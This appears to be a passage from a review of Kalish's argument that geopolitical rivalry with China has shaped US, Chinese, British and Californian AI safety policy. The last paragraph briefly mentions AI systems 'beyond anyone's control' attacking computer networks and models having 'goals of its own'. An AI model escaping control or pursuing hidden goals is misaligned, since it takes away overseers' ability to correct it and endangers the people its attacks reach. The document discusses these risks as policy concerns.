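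He writes that the Biden administration was receptive at first, but that after political division and pressure to deregulate, the US government went back to treating AI as a strategic asset. Chinese leaders supported AI ethics principles and gave experts a place in official institutions, but put ideological conformity and national security first.

Much of what happened after he finished supports him. Proposals that fit the rivalry with China are the easiest to get adopted. Trump justified lighter regulation by the need to stay ahead of China. When his administration did restrict a frontier model, it barred foreigners from using it. House leaders of both parties support adding tighter controls on chip sales to China to the annual defence bill, but there is no such agreement on audits of frontier models.

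The British institute is a partial exception, having survived two changes of prime minister, a change of governing party and a change of name. But no major AI developer is based in Britain, so the government gives up little by testing other countries' models and can gain influence by doing it well. If Kalish is right, we would expect less resistance there than in Washington. We would also expect the American request of September 2026, when rivalry over AI briefly threatened the institute's supply of models.

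State laws are harder for Kalish to explain. Legislators in California, home to most of the leading American developers, acted while the White House was warning that regulation would help China. They do not run foreign policy, which may have made the warning easier to ignore. Their first attempt failed mainly because companies and investors opposed it and Newsom worried about an industry important to his state. Domestic business interests can therefore explain some of the weakness that Kalish attributes to competition between countries.

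Competition has also helped some safety work. Trump's officials would not license AI models to protect humanity's long-term future, but they asked the National Security Agency to test whether the models could attack computer networks. The tests could reduce the danger from both foreign hackers and AI systems beyond anyone's control, since both might exploit the same weaknesses. They are less likely to reveal whether a model has goals of its own, the problem that first interested many of the advocates.
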